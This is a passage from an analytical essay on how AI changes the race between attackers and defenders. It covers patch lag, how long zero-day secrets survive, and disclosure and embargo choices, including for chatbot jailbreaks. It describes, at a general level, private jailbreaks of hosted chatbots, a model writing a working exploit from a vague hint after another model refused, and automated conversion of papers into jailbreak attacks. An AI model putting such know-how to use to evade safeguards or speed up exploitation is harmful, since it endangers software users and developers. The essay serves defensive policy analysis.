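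CodeMender, also from Google, writes the fixes. People review its patches before sending them to open-source projects, whose maintainers decide whether to accept them. Acceptance is a better end point for measuring the gap than the writing of the patch, because someone who knows the program has agreed to the change. Even then, users aren't protected until the project releases the patch and they install it.

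In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and other organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The aim was to let them repair important software before such models became widely available. At the launch Anthropic reported many serious flaws, most of which the software's makers had not yet patched. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how many were fixed, and a worse measure of how many computers were protected.

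Defenders can have a language model write detection rules for malicious files and jailbreaks. The model drafts rules quickly, but this is useful only if they are accurate. A test should report how many rules fail to run, how many attacks and variants the rules miss, and how many harmless files or requests they flag. The text patterns in *Rapid Response* were weakest against variants.

False alarms also add up when rules become easy to write. Suppose a model produces 100 rules, each of which wrongly flags one harmless file in 100,000. If the rules wrongly flag different files, together they flag about one in 1,000. The product in the earlier example, which checks 100 million files a day, would then raise 100,000 false alarms daily, ten times as many as in that example. Its maker would have to test the rules together as well as one by one.

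PaperCut's response shows how testing limits the benefit of quick fixes. The first emergency patch came out at most about a day after the warning, but watchTowr soon found a way around it. The second broke some customers' logins and some older database connections. The third repaired these faults and added further protection, and the fully tested release followed 13.5 days after the first patch. If an AI system had written the first patch in a minute, PaperCut would have saved at most about a day out of two weeks. A tool that found the bypass and the broken logins before release would have been more useful.

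AI may have helped Synack's customers repair flaws faster. Their average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Synack reports the same 25-day drop for critical flaws alone, so these averages may cover only critical flaws. Synack credits continuous testing, which combines AI tools with human testers, but its figures don't separate the effect of the AI tools from that of the testers.

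### Head starts and slow installers

The argument that AI favours defenders rests on their better access to code and models. A software maker has the source code, can search all of it before release, and knows how the program should behave. The PaperCut attacker had to find the flaws by comparing two published versions. If the maker also gets the best model months before attackers do, as in Project Glasswing, it can remove flaws that nobody has exploited yet. If it removes them before releasing the software, customers get the full benefit without having to install a fix.

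Older software is a harder case because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Verizon's patching records from the previous section can be used to estimate the harm this causes.

| Time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack | Share of cases still open when they strike |
|---|---|
| Four weeks | 35% |
| One week | 60–70% |
| Four hours | Nearly all |

These figures cover flaws that attackers were known to be using, so customers may install other patches even more slowly. When attackers needed weeks, a customer who patched within a fortnight was usually safe. The same customer is now exposed for most of that fortnight, even though neither the maker nor the customer has slowed down.

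AI-written fixes could widen the gap for a while. If a model finds ten times as many flaws in old software, customers will receive many more patches and may fall further behind in installing them. Each patch also gives attackers another chance to find a flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

The defenders' head start therefore matters most where installation takes little or no time, as with unreleased software, hosted services and programs that update themselves. For self-hosted software such as PaperCut, slow installation can cancel most of the benefit. The maker of such software may protect more customers by using AI to make automatic updates safer than by using it to write patches faster.

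Attackers have less time left to save on known flaws than defenders do. Once an attack takes four hours, a better model can save at most those four hours, while defenders who take 43 days could save weeks. The gap could therefore shrink, even though AI has so far helped attackers more at this stage. That depends on defenders installing patches faster, and on attackers not using AI to find many more zero-days, which they can exploit without waiting for a patch.

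### Stages that AI has shortened

The table lists a stage as shortened only where someone has measured a time or rate. The figures for chatbot defences come from the earlier section on jailbreaks and from Sangfor's system.

| Side | Stage | Has AI measurably shortened it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Finding unknown flaws | Not shown | Exploited zero-days went from 100 to 78 to 90 between 2023 and 2025 |
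| Attackers | Turning a patch into an attack | Probably | Under 4 hours for PaperCut, with no matching attacker without AI |
| Attackers | Attacking many victims | Yes | 78 organisations in the first hour |
| Attackers | Taking over a victim's network | In some cases | 5 to 144 minutes, but at only 12 victims |
| Defenders | Finding flaws | Likely, but no time measured | AI Cyber Challenge, Big Sleep and Project Glasswing |
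| Defenders | Writing software patches | Likely, but no time measured | AI Cyber Challenge and CodeMender |
| Defenders | Adding a published jailbreak to a test suite | Yes, for the coding work | 28.2 minutes on average |
| Defenders | Retraining a safeguard classifier | Yes | From days or weeks to hours at Sangfor |
| Defenders | Testing software patches | Not shown | PaperCut's fully tested release took 13.5 days from the first patch |
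| Defenders | Installing patches | No | Verizon's median rose from 32 to 43 days |

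## Judging whether secrecy favours attackers

Defenders can't respond to an attack they don't know exists, however fast they become. But some attacks stay secret for years and others for days, so the common view that secrecy gives attackers a lasting advantage fits some attacks much better than others.

### Testing in private

An attacker can buy an endpoint security product, install it on a spare computer and keep changing a piece of malware until the product misses it. The product's maker can't test against the attacker's techniques in the same way, because it usually sees a new one only after somebody has used it, and by then the attacker has thrown away every version that failed. An attacker can also test attacks on a chatbot or an image classifier by querying it and learning from the answers.

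How private this testing is depends on the product. If the product runs entirely on the attacker's machine, its maker learns nothing. But many products do part of their work on the maker's servers, so an attacker who tests offline doesn't find out how the full product would respond, and testing online may send samples to the maker. The attacker in the Sophos case was exposed through a test machine. Attackers can't test a hosted chatbot offline, so every attempt reaches the developer.

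A secret also becomes harder to keep the more an attacker uses it, and somebody else may find it in the meantime. A simple model combines the two risks:

chance that the secret survives = (1 − r)^t × (1 − d)^n

- r is the chance per year that somebody else finds the secret and makes it public.
- t is the number of years the attacker keeps it.
- d is the risk of exposure each time the attacker uses it.
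- n is the number of uses.

The risk that others will discover a secret attack technique matters mainly to attackers who hoard it. If each use carries a 1% risk of exposure, a gang that attacks 100 companies in a year has a 37% chance of keeping the technique secret. Adding a 5.7% yearly risk of discovery by others lowers this only to 35%. Under the same assumptions, a spy agency that uses the technique twice in five years has a 73% chance of keeping it secret, and nearly all of its risk comes from discovery by others.

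Scale helps defenders against the gang because a security company sees attacks on all its customers, and evidence from one victim can be enough to protect the rest. It helps much less against the spy agency, which leaves evidence with only two victims.

### How long secrets have lasted

Bilge and Dumitras, in *Before We Knew It* (2012), measured how long attackers had used secret flaws. They searched download records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, and checked which files had appeared before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. According to eWeek, the attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months.

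The average is probably too short, because the method can find only flaws that eventually became public. But secrecy also limited the damage. Attackers who knew of a secret flaw typically had most of a year to exploit it, but they used it against only a few victims. After disclosure, many more attackers exploited these flaws, and the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

The best evidence on exploits that their owners may never have used comes from the US research organisation RAND. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from BUSBY, their name for a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The data cover 2002 to 2016. The dates were good enough for a survival analysis of 127 of the exploits.

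On average, 6.9 years passed between the group discovering a flaw and somebody else publicly disclosing it. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the software it affected predicted how long an exploit lasted, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, so exploits usually lasted far longer than they took to build.

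The study's other well-known figure is about 5.7%, the share of the stockpile that others found and disclosed in a year. At that rate every year, a secret would have a 75% chance of surviving five years (0.943^5). Yet in the same data, half of the exploits were gone after 5.07 years.

The two results differ because the 5.7% is a median of widely varying yearly figures, so it gives little weight to the years in which the group lost many exploits. The yearly figures also count exploits whose status nobody could establish, which makes the share lost look smaller. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5% a year. Anyone planning for five years should therefore assume that about half of such secrets will survive, rather than the three quarters implied by the 5.7% figure.

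In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, estimates much shorter lives, with an average nearer one year and a maximum of three. This is one seller's impression, but exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders also lasted only 1.4 years on average. Exploits that have been for sale may have shorter lives because more people know about them.

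| Basis | Lost per year | Survive five years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's yearly figure | 5.7% | 75% | 11.8 years |
| RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 13.5% | 48% | 4.8 years |
| A hypothetical high rate | 50% | 3% | 1 year |
| Brown's average life of one year | 63% | 0.7% | 8 months |

### Why another study found more rediscovery

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in four open-source projects. Two separate parties had reported the same flaw in 12.7% of cases overall. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library, but that project kept poor records. Those records don't credit the second discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed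 for years.

The two studies drew on very different flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had already reported to the software's maker, so outsiders could evidently find them. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that professionals had turned into exploits and kept secret. Google also pays for reports of flaws in Chrome and Android, which attracts more people to search the same code.

The studies also count different events. Herr and colleagues count a second report even if it only reaches a company's private records, whereas the RAND study treats an exploit as surviving until the flaw becomes public. Herr and colleagues could observe second reports only until the maker released a patch, because few people report a flaw after that. Their method therefore misses later discoveries, and the real difference between the two groups of flaws may be larger than the published rates suggest.

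It would be wrong to apply the Android rate year after year, which would give a flaw a 29% chance of surviving five years. More than 60% of the second reports for Android and Chrome came within a month of the first. This may mean that people tend to search the same places at the same time, and that a flaw that survives the first months is fairly safe from rediscovery. Or patches may simply have soon stopped further reports from being counted.

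Critics of government stockpiles want to know how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which neither study measures. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND instead measured how often secrets became public. That is still the right kind of figure for estimating how long an attacker can keep using a secret, but it may not apply to attack techniques, because both studies count individual flaws.

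### Does AI make hoarding less worthwhile?

Geenens (2026), who works for the security company Radware, argues in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that AI makes others more likely to find a secret flaw independently, so the flaw loses its value sooner and its owner has a reason to use it quickly. He gives no figure for how often flaws are rediscovered.

The arithmetic supports the argument in the case of long-term stockpiles. If the share of secrets lost each year rose from 5.7% to 50%, the chance of keeping a secret for five years would fall from 75% to 3%. But an attacker who plans to use a secret within three months would have only a 16% chance of losing it first, up from 1.5%, and so would have little reason to change plans.

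AI may also make lost secrets cheaper to replace. A group that wants to keep ten exploits ready has to replace about one every two years at the lower rate and five a year at the higher rate. If AI cut the cost of finding and building an exploit by 90%, replacing five a year would cost slightly less than the group used to spend at the lower rate. The group would be just as dangerous, even though each secret would be worth less.

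The clearest sign of more rediscovery in 2026 comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers and phones. Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer whom Willison (2026) quotes, said that the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in about two years. He said that most of the recent reports were correct, and that every day some bug was now reported by more than one person, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), saw duplicates arrive within the few days it took to merge a fix.

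The Linux kernel's developers have changed their guide to reporting bugs, *security bugs*, as a result. Anyone who finds a bug with AI must now treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called these bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

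These are maintainers' observations and don't give a yearly rate, but public records allow a rough estimate. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. If a hoarder's flaws were as easy to find as these, and RAND's yearly rate of 5.7% had still applied in 2025, the hoarder would now lose between 30% and 48% of them a year. Between 4% and 17% would survive five years. (Multiplying 5.7% by 6 and 11 would give yearly losses of 34% and 63%, which are too high because an attacker can lose each secret only once.)

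That estimate is probably too high for a professional stockpile. Lbath and colleagues knew the age of the code for most kernel bugs but for only 2% to 3% of other records, so the increase may be smaller outside the kernel. Professionals also tend to keep flaws that are hard to find. The rate could fall again once people have searched the existing code, although Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of that by October.

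A test by the security company Echo suggests the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and the other 100 were each found by a single model.

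Echo's result and the maintainers' reports are compatible, because the kernel has far more than three searchers. If each search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, three independent searches will find it 14% of the time and thirty will find it 79% of the time. *HoF-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation. Across repeated runs, less advanced models rediscovered most of a set of AI-discovered flaws, but no single run found most of them. Repeating the search helped, and spreading the same number of runs over different models helped more. The test made the task easier by giving the models the files containing the flaws.

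Even a hint about an unpatched flaw can make it much easier to find. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found one when told roughly what it was about. An attacker with the same hint could have exploited the flaw well before the patch came out.

If hoarders were rushing to use the flaws they hold, more flaws should come under attack before or at disclosure. Lbath and colleagues found no such change. In every year from 2022 to mid-2026, between 24% and 30% of the flaws that the US government soon listed as exploited were listed by the day their public record appeared. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, similarly reports that few of the flaws found by AI have been attacked. Neither source includes attacks that nobody has noticed.

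AI has therefore probably made it less worthwhile for attackers to hoard old flaws in open-source software that many people check for flaws. The case is weaker for closed software and obscure devices, where outsiders usually lack the source code and fewer people look. There is little evidence so far that attackers have responded by using the flaws they hoard sooner.

### Secrets that defenders keep

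Defenders now hold large stockpiles of software flaws too. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May 2026, Anthropic's model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about nine in ten, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. Lbath and colleagues report that by November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 629 of the flaws.

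Rediscovery is also a danger here. At a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, a flaw that waits six months for a fix has a 29% chance of being found by someone else in that time. This does no harm if the finder reports it, but an attacker could exploit a flaw that defenders had known about for months.

Makers of security products also hide their detection logic, and AI developers withhold details of their safeguards and many of the jailbreaks they know about. Some programmes that reward people for finding flaws or jailbreaks require participants to keep them confidential. Confidentiality gives the developer time to fix its own model, but another developer whose model has the same weakness learns nothing, and its lag may not have started by the time the first developer's ends.

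Companies also sell information about attackers to a limited number of customers. Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the feeds of two leading vendors, which list signs of an attack such as malicious addresses and files. The two feeds had almost no overlap with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed the same sign, it appeared in one feed about a month later than in the other.

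The low overlap weakens the argument that defenders benefit from seeing many attacks at once. Each vendor may see many attacks, but a customer of one vendor misses most of what the other knows. Some of the gap may be harmless, because the vendors have different customers and attackers often change their addresses. The month's delay is harder to justify, since one vendor already had the information. In interviews, customers seemed to care more about saving their analysts' time than about wide coverage, so vendors may have little commercial reason to close the gap.

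Secrecy also makes the lag harder to measure. Herr and colleagues asked Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others for anonymised records of reported flaws, but Google was the only major software company to provide any. RAND's data are also private, so nobody outside can check its 6.9-year figure.

### Hiding a defence

The best argument for hiding a defence is that it makes attackers work harder. Keeping the weights of Gmail's file sorter secret made the sorter harder to fool, which delayed attackers but didn't fix the weakness. The advantage shrank once the researchers trained more substitute models.

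The main argument against keeping a defence secret is that if few people can examine it, it may be much weaker than its maker believes. Outsiders found such weaknesses in the image defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested and in Anthropic's two-classifier design. Buyers also can't easily tell a strong secret defence from a weak one, so the maker has less reason to improve it.

A determined attacker can buy or query the product to learn much of what the researchers who broke those defences knew, as Skylight's bypass of Cylance suggests. A supporter of secrecy could still fairly reply that casual attackers have less information than those researchers did.

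Cryptographers settled a similar dispute long ago by assuming that the attacker knows everything about a cipher except its key, which users can change quickly. The same approach works reasonably well here. A developer can let outsiders examine a safeguard's design and keep secret the parts it can replace within hours or days of a leak, such as a classifier's weights or the score at which it blocks a prompt. If the defence depends on nobody knowing its design, a leak may force the developer to start again.

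### A judgement for each kind of attack

For malware, secrecy clearly favours attackers who choose a few valuable targets. They can privately test their malware against many security products, and they leave little evidence. The 312-day average and the long-lived secrets in the RAND data both support this, although the data are old. The advantage is much smaller in mass attacks, where each victim gives security companies another chance to notice. AI is likely to shorten the time that flaws in widely searched open-source code stay secret, but a patient attacker can still choose software that fewer people examine. Defenders would gain more from sharing evidence of attacks than from keeping their detection methods secret.

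For jailbreaks of hosted chatbots, attackers have a moderate advantage that developers could reduce. Private jailbreaks can last for months, as the Discord group's prompts did in 2023. But the group had to send those prompts to OpenAI's servers every time it used them, so better monitoring could have exposed them sooner. A developer is right to hide its classifier's current settings, provided that independent testers can attack the whole system and publish their findings after a fix. Attackers have a much greater advantage with open-weight models, because they can find and use a jailbreak without sending anything to the developer.

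Secrecy matters least for adversarial examples. The basic method has been public since 2013 and still works, so an attacker doesn't need a secret technique. Hiding a model's weights gives its owner some protection, but an attacker can often succeed without them. A company that relies on hidden weights should at least have its model tested by people with access to them, because the company may not notice a successful attack.

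## Deciding whether to publish, share or withhold a technique

Anyone who finds a new attack technique has to decide who should hear about it, and that decision can shorten or lengthen the lag for everyone else. The finder may be a researcher who got past several chatbots' safeguards, or an analyst who noticed something new in a break-in to a customer's systems. Either one has five main options and can combine them over time.

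| Option | Who learns of the technique | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Everyone | Attackers can use it before any defence exists |
| Coordinated disclosure | The maker first, everyone else after a fix or a deadline | Customers can't protect themselves in the meantime |
| Share within a trusted group | Chosen companies or agencies | Outsiders stay exposed, and any member may leak it |
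| Release a tool | Everyone, in a form they can run | Unskilled attackers can use it too |
| Withhold | Nobody | Defenders don't start work until someone else finds it |

The choice depends on whether a fix exists or the maker could soon build one, whether the people at risk can install it, how likely attackers are to know the technique already, and how much publication would help attackers and defenders. No single factor is enough to decide. Publishing a flaw can be dangerous even when a fix is ready if most customers need six weeks to install it, and secrecy does little good once criminals are using the technique.

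### Swire's four cases

Security specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, whereas a wartime slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) tried to work out when each slogan is right by sorting cases according to how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
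|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

The location of a minefield fits the military case, because an enemy who knew it would walk around the mines, and outsiders can do little to improve the minefield. A finished patch for a flaw that criminals already exploit fits the open-source case. The address of a server running a current attack fits the information-sharing case, because defenders can block the address, but the attacker will move once the address is public.

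Secrecy works best against a first attack, and much less well if attackers can easily try again and learn each time, as they often can with software. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire uses a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. With a chatbot, L depends partly on the developer. An attacker learns at once from a refusal that a prompt has failed, but learns almost nothing from a monitor that silently flags the conversation for later review. A developer therefore has more reason to keep the details of a silent monitor secret than those of a filter that visibly blocks prompts.

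Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many outside users, no way to reach only the friendly ones and nobody who can order them to install a defence. Self-hosted software such as PaperCut fits these conditions quite well, but a hosted chatbot doesn't, because its developer can install the defence alone.

The model's variables can only be high or low, and some of them are hard to observe. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison of computer and physical security, arguing that people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hack. A finder who uses the model and has seen no attacks may therefore wrongly conclude that attackers don't know the technique.

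### Why publication may help less in AI

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from software security. One, who had helped replicate the model, pointed out that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

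Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the comparison with software flaws assumes too much about how easily misuse of AI can be fixed. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social life. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

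Having a detector doesn't necessarily make a technique safe to publish. The researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the remaining articles were harder to detect. An attacker who has the detector can filter articles the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publishing a technique mainly helps attackers who can apply it but couldn't have discovered it, since the most capable could have found it themselves and the least capable can't use it. Publishing code extends the benefit to less skilled attackers, and AI has had a similar effect since 2020. The automated system in *Jailbreak Foundry* turned papers into working attacks in about half an hour each, so leaving the code out of a paper now holds back fewer people.

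Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that a technique can be published because somebody else would soon publish it anyway, since every researcher could say the same. They suggest choosing the rule that the whole field should follow. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Their argument is mainly about people using AI against society, so it applies unevenly to attacks on AI models. A hosted chatbot resembles software with automatic updates, while an open-weight model is closer to their example of master keys. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

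Keeping adversarial examples secret would probably not have worked better than publishing them. The method has been public since 2013 and still has no general defence, which seems to support the case for secrecy. But the partial defences also came from public research, and there is little sign that criminals have used the published calculations.

### What a deadline does to the maker

A maker has a stronger reason to fix a flaw if customers will soon hear about it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, measured this effect with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which both tracked software flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, or about 2.4 times as likely. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were also quicker with severe flaws and slower with flaws that CERT/CC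 had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had good contacts with them. (The team published a journal version in 2010.)

The data are two decades old, and publication can save less time when a maker already patches promptly. An earlier patch also doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks. If a maker would take 60 days to fix a flaw in private but 31 days after immediate publication, publishing exposes users for 31 days, while keeping the flaw private exposes them for 60 days if attackers already know about it and for none if they don't. Publication then reduces average exposure only if the chance that attackers already know is above 31/60, or about 52%.

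The real threshold could be higher or lower. Bilge and Dumitras found that publication attracts many more attackers. This makes each exposed day more dangerous, but publication also lets customers switch off the faulty feature or disconnect the machine while they wait for a fix. A private report with a publication deadline keeps much of the pressure on the maker without immediately telling attackers. If AI makes it more likely that attackers already know, the deadline should be shorter.

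But maintainers may not be able to meet a shorter deadline. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Roughly three quarters of the reports contained something worth examining. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, was also taking three or four weeks to assign a flaw's public number, up from two or three days.

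### A jailbreak that works on several chatbots

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from several developers has to apply the four questions to each developer separately. Developers of hosted chatbots can probably retrain a classifier within days, but no fix will reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Other people may well know the jailbreak, since users share and reword prompts, but the finder can rarely be sure.

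The finder should normally tell all the affected developers on the same day and propose one publication date. With ordinary software, the first company's patch can reveal the flaw in other companies' products. That risk is smaller with hosted chatbots, because outsiders can't download the old and new classifiers to compare them, so each developer can install its defence as soon as it is ready.

After that date, the finder can describe the general method and how often it worked, and share the working prompts only with developers and trusted testers. Waiting longer to publish would help only future versions of the open-weight model, because copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable. So if the jailbreak produces dangerous weapons information, the finder may reasonably decide never to publish the details.

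In practice, the finder may not know whom to contact or whether a developer will threaten legal action. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, made three proposals to deal with this:

- Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and follow agreed rules when testing.
- Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.
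- A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone whose system might have the same flaw.

The third proposal would help most here, because telling only one developer about a technique does nothing to shorten the lag for the others. The centre would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need good security. None of the proposals would make a developer act on a report. For example, the researchers who fooled Grok with altered pictures offered xAI two months and got no reply.

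Developers' own reward schemes are narrower. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against biological and similar weapons. OpenAI's scheme required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before signing one, researchers should check whether it lets them warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

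### When a hint is enough

Coordinated disclosure usually involves an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Embargoes are especially hard for open-source projects, which normally discuss and test their patches in public.

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a patch for a flaw in an OCaml web library. The flaw could let an outsider read files that a web server should not expose. A fix like this normally takes a few days, and the release follows a week or two later. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving attempts to exploit this kind of flaw within about ten minutes.

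The timing suggests that someone runs programs that watch public code for security fixes. It isn't proof, because websites constantly receive similar probes. A fair test would compare the probes in those ten minutes with those on an ordinary day.

Madhavapeddy also found that Claude Fable refused to look for the flaw, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working exploit from a vague description in under a minute, according to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*. The refusal gave no protection because another capable model was available. This was one fairly simple kind of flaw, so others may take much longer to find from a hint.

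If attackers can work this quickly, the danger begins with the first public trace of a flaw, which may be a draft patch or even a message saying that a security release is coming. An analyst who measures the lag from the official announcement would then underestimate it, by a week or two in Madhavapeddy's example.

### The PHP2Shell embargo

PHP is the programming language behind many websites. The two PHP2Shell flaws let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. The AI model ChatGPT Sol had found them, and the finders and maintainers were keeping them under embargo until a patch was ready.

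| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record an attempted attack |
| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | Another set of decoys receives a request that resembles an attack |
| 21 October, about 16 hours later | PHP releases the patches |
| 21 October, 16:21 UTC | A second kind of attack reaches the same decoys |

The times for 20 and 21 October come from *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) by OffSeq, a security company. It recorded only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours, and its decoys could capture attempts but not show whether they would have worked.

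Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes how someone broke the embargo by posting about the flaws on the discussion site Hacker News, hoping to warn people who update on PHP's four-week cycle. The user said a contact had told them there was no embargo. Other people had leaked the news too.

That may not explain the attempt on 17 October, which Moses traces to an address associated with a commercial anonymity service. The attacker could also have found the flaws independently or heard of them much earlier. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years. If the cause was a leak, fewer people should know about a flaw, but only a faster patch protects against independent discovery.

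The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know about a flaw. If each of 50 people has a 1% chance of leaking it, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. With five people it is about 5%. But preparing a coordinated release of widely used software often takes many people, including those who package it for different operating systems and those who run hosting services.

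Clearer instructions might have prevented the forum post. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published two months earlier, warns that GitHub's private form for security reports has no field for an embargo or disclosure date. Maintainers and finders have to agree on a date themselves. If they write it at the top of every message about the flaw, recipients will at least know there is an embargo.

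The embargo still did some good. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity didn't begin until shortly after the patches came out. Before then, most attackers seem not to have known about the flaws or not to have been ready to exploit them. Publishing the flaws without a patch would probably have led to mass attacks sooner.

### What could replace embargoes

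According to tl;dr sec, Madhavapeddy considers three replacements and finds a weakness in each. The first is to prepare patches in a private copy of the project. GitHub offers such copies, but they don't connect to the project's automatic tests, so a maintainer has to choose between keeping a patch hidden and testing it well. PaperCut's emergency patches showed how a rushed fix can fail.

A project could also release every fix as soon as it is ready, as Google does with its Chrome browser. This works for Chrome because it is a single program that Google updates directly. A software library, like SQLite, reaches most users only through the products that include it.

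The third replacement is for companies that carry web traffic to block the attack before customers install the patch. Small open-source projects have no such network, but a security product can do something similar. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released patches for a serious set of flaws on 17 July 2026, and attackers began probing for the flaws within hours. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that the company gave its paying customers a firewall rule that same day. Users of its free version got the rule 30 days later, on 16 August. They could install WordPress's patch at once, but those who didn't had no Wordfence rule during that time, while exploit code circulated.

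Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl have had people report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and have kept only high and critical ones private. daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* describes the policy. Over the past few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of reports below high severity, so the change removes most of the work the team has to do in secret.

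The curl team made the change mainly because its members were overwhelmed. They also hope outsiders will check the fixes before release. Previously, whenever the team announced a set of flaws, people with AI tools immediately searched the fixes for mistakes and similar flaws nearby. The team accepts that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the less serious flaws.

Companies that rely on scanners face a further disadvantage. Discussion of a flaw is public from the start, but the curl team sends the details to the public flaw database only when it releases the fix, perhaps several weeks later. An attacker who watches the project directly will therefore know about the flaw before a company whose scanner relies on the database.

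Severe flaws still need an embargo, preferably a short one. If others would independently find half of such flaws within a year, a given flaw has a 16% chance of being found during a 90-day embargo, compared with less than 3% during a 14-day embargo. But the team fixing the flaw also needs time for testing. After receiving a report of a severe flaw on 15 September 2026, the curl team cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six, but decided against a faster release for fear of causing new problems.

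For open-source software, the best replacement is probably a mixture of these methods. Maintainers can fix minor flaws in public and keep severe ones within a very small group for days or weeks. They can also give firewall makers a blocking rule to release with the patch. The Linux kernel goes further by treating AI-found bugs as public, a rule that suits projects that receive many duplicate reports.

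### Releasing a tool and taking it back

An attack tool can help defenders test their systems, but it also spares attackers the work of building one. Which side benefits more depends partly on when the tool is released. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises an older study of 15 months of data. In about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead in the other six. The researchers concluded that the timing of exploit code could favour either side.

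Withdrawing a tool is much harder than releasing it. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, an agentic attack framework, in late September 2026. On 26 November the company ended the open-source version, saying that attackers were increasingly using such tools. It now offers a closed edition only to businesses whose identity it has verified.

By then, users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project on GitHub. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies were still available after the withdrawal. ThreatBook can stop improving the free version, which may matter more as the copies age, but it can't stop people from running or changing those copies.

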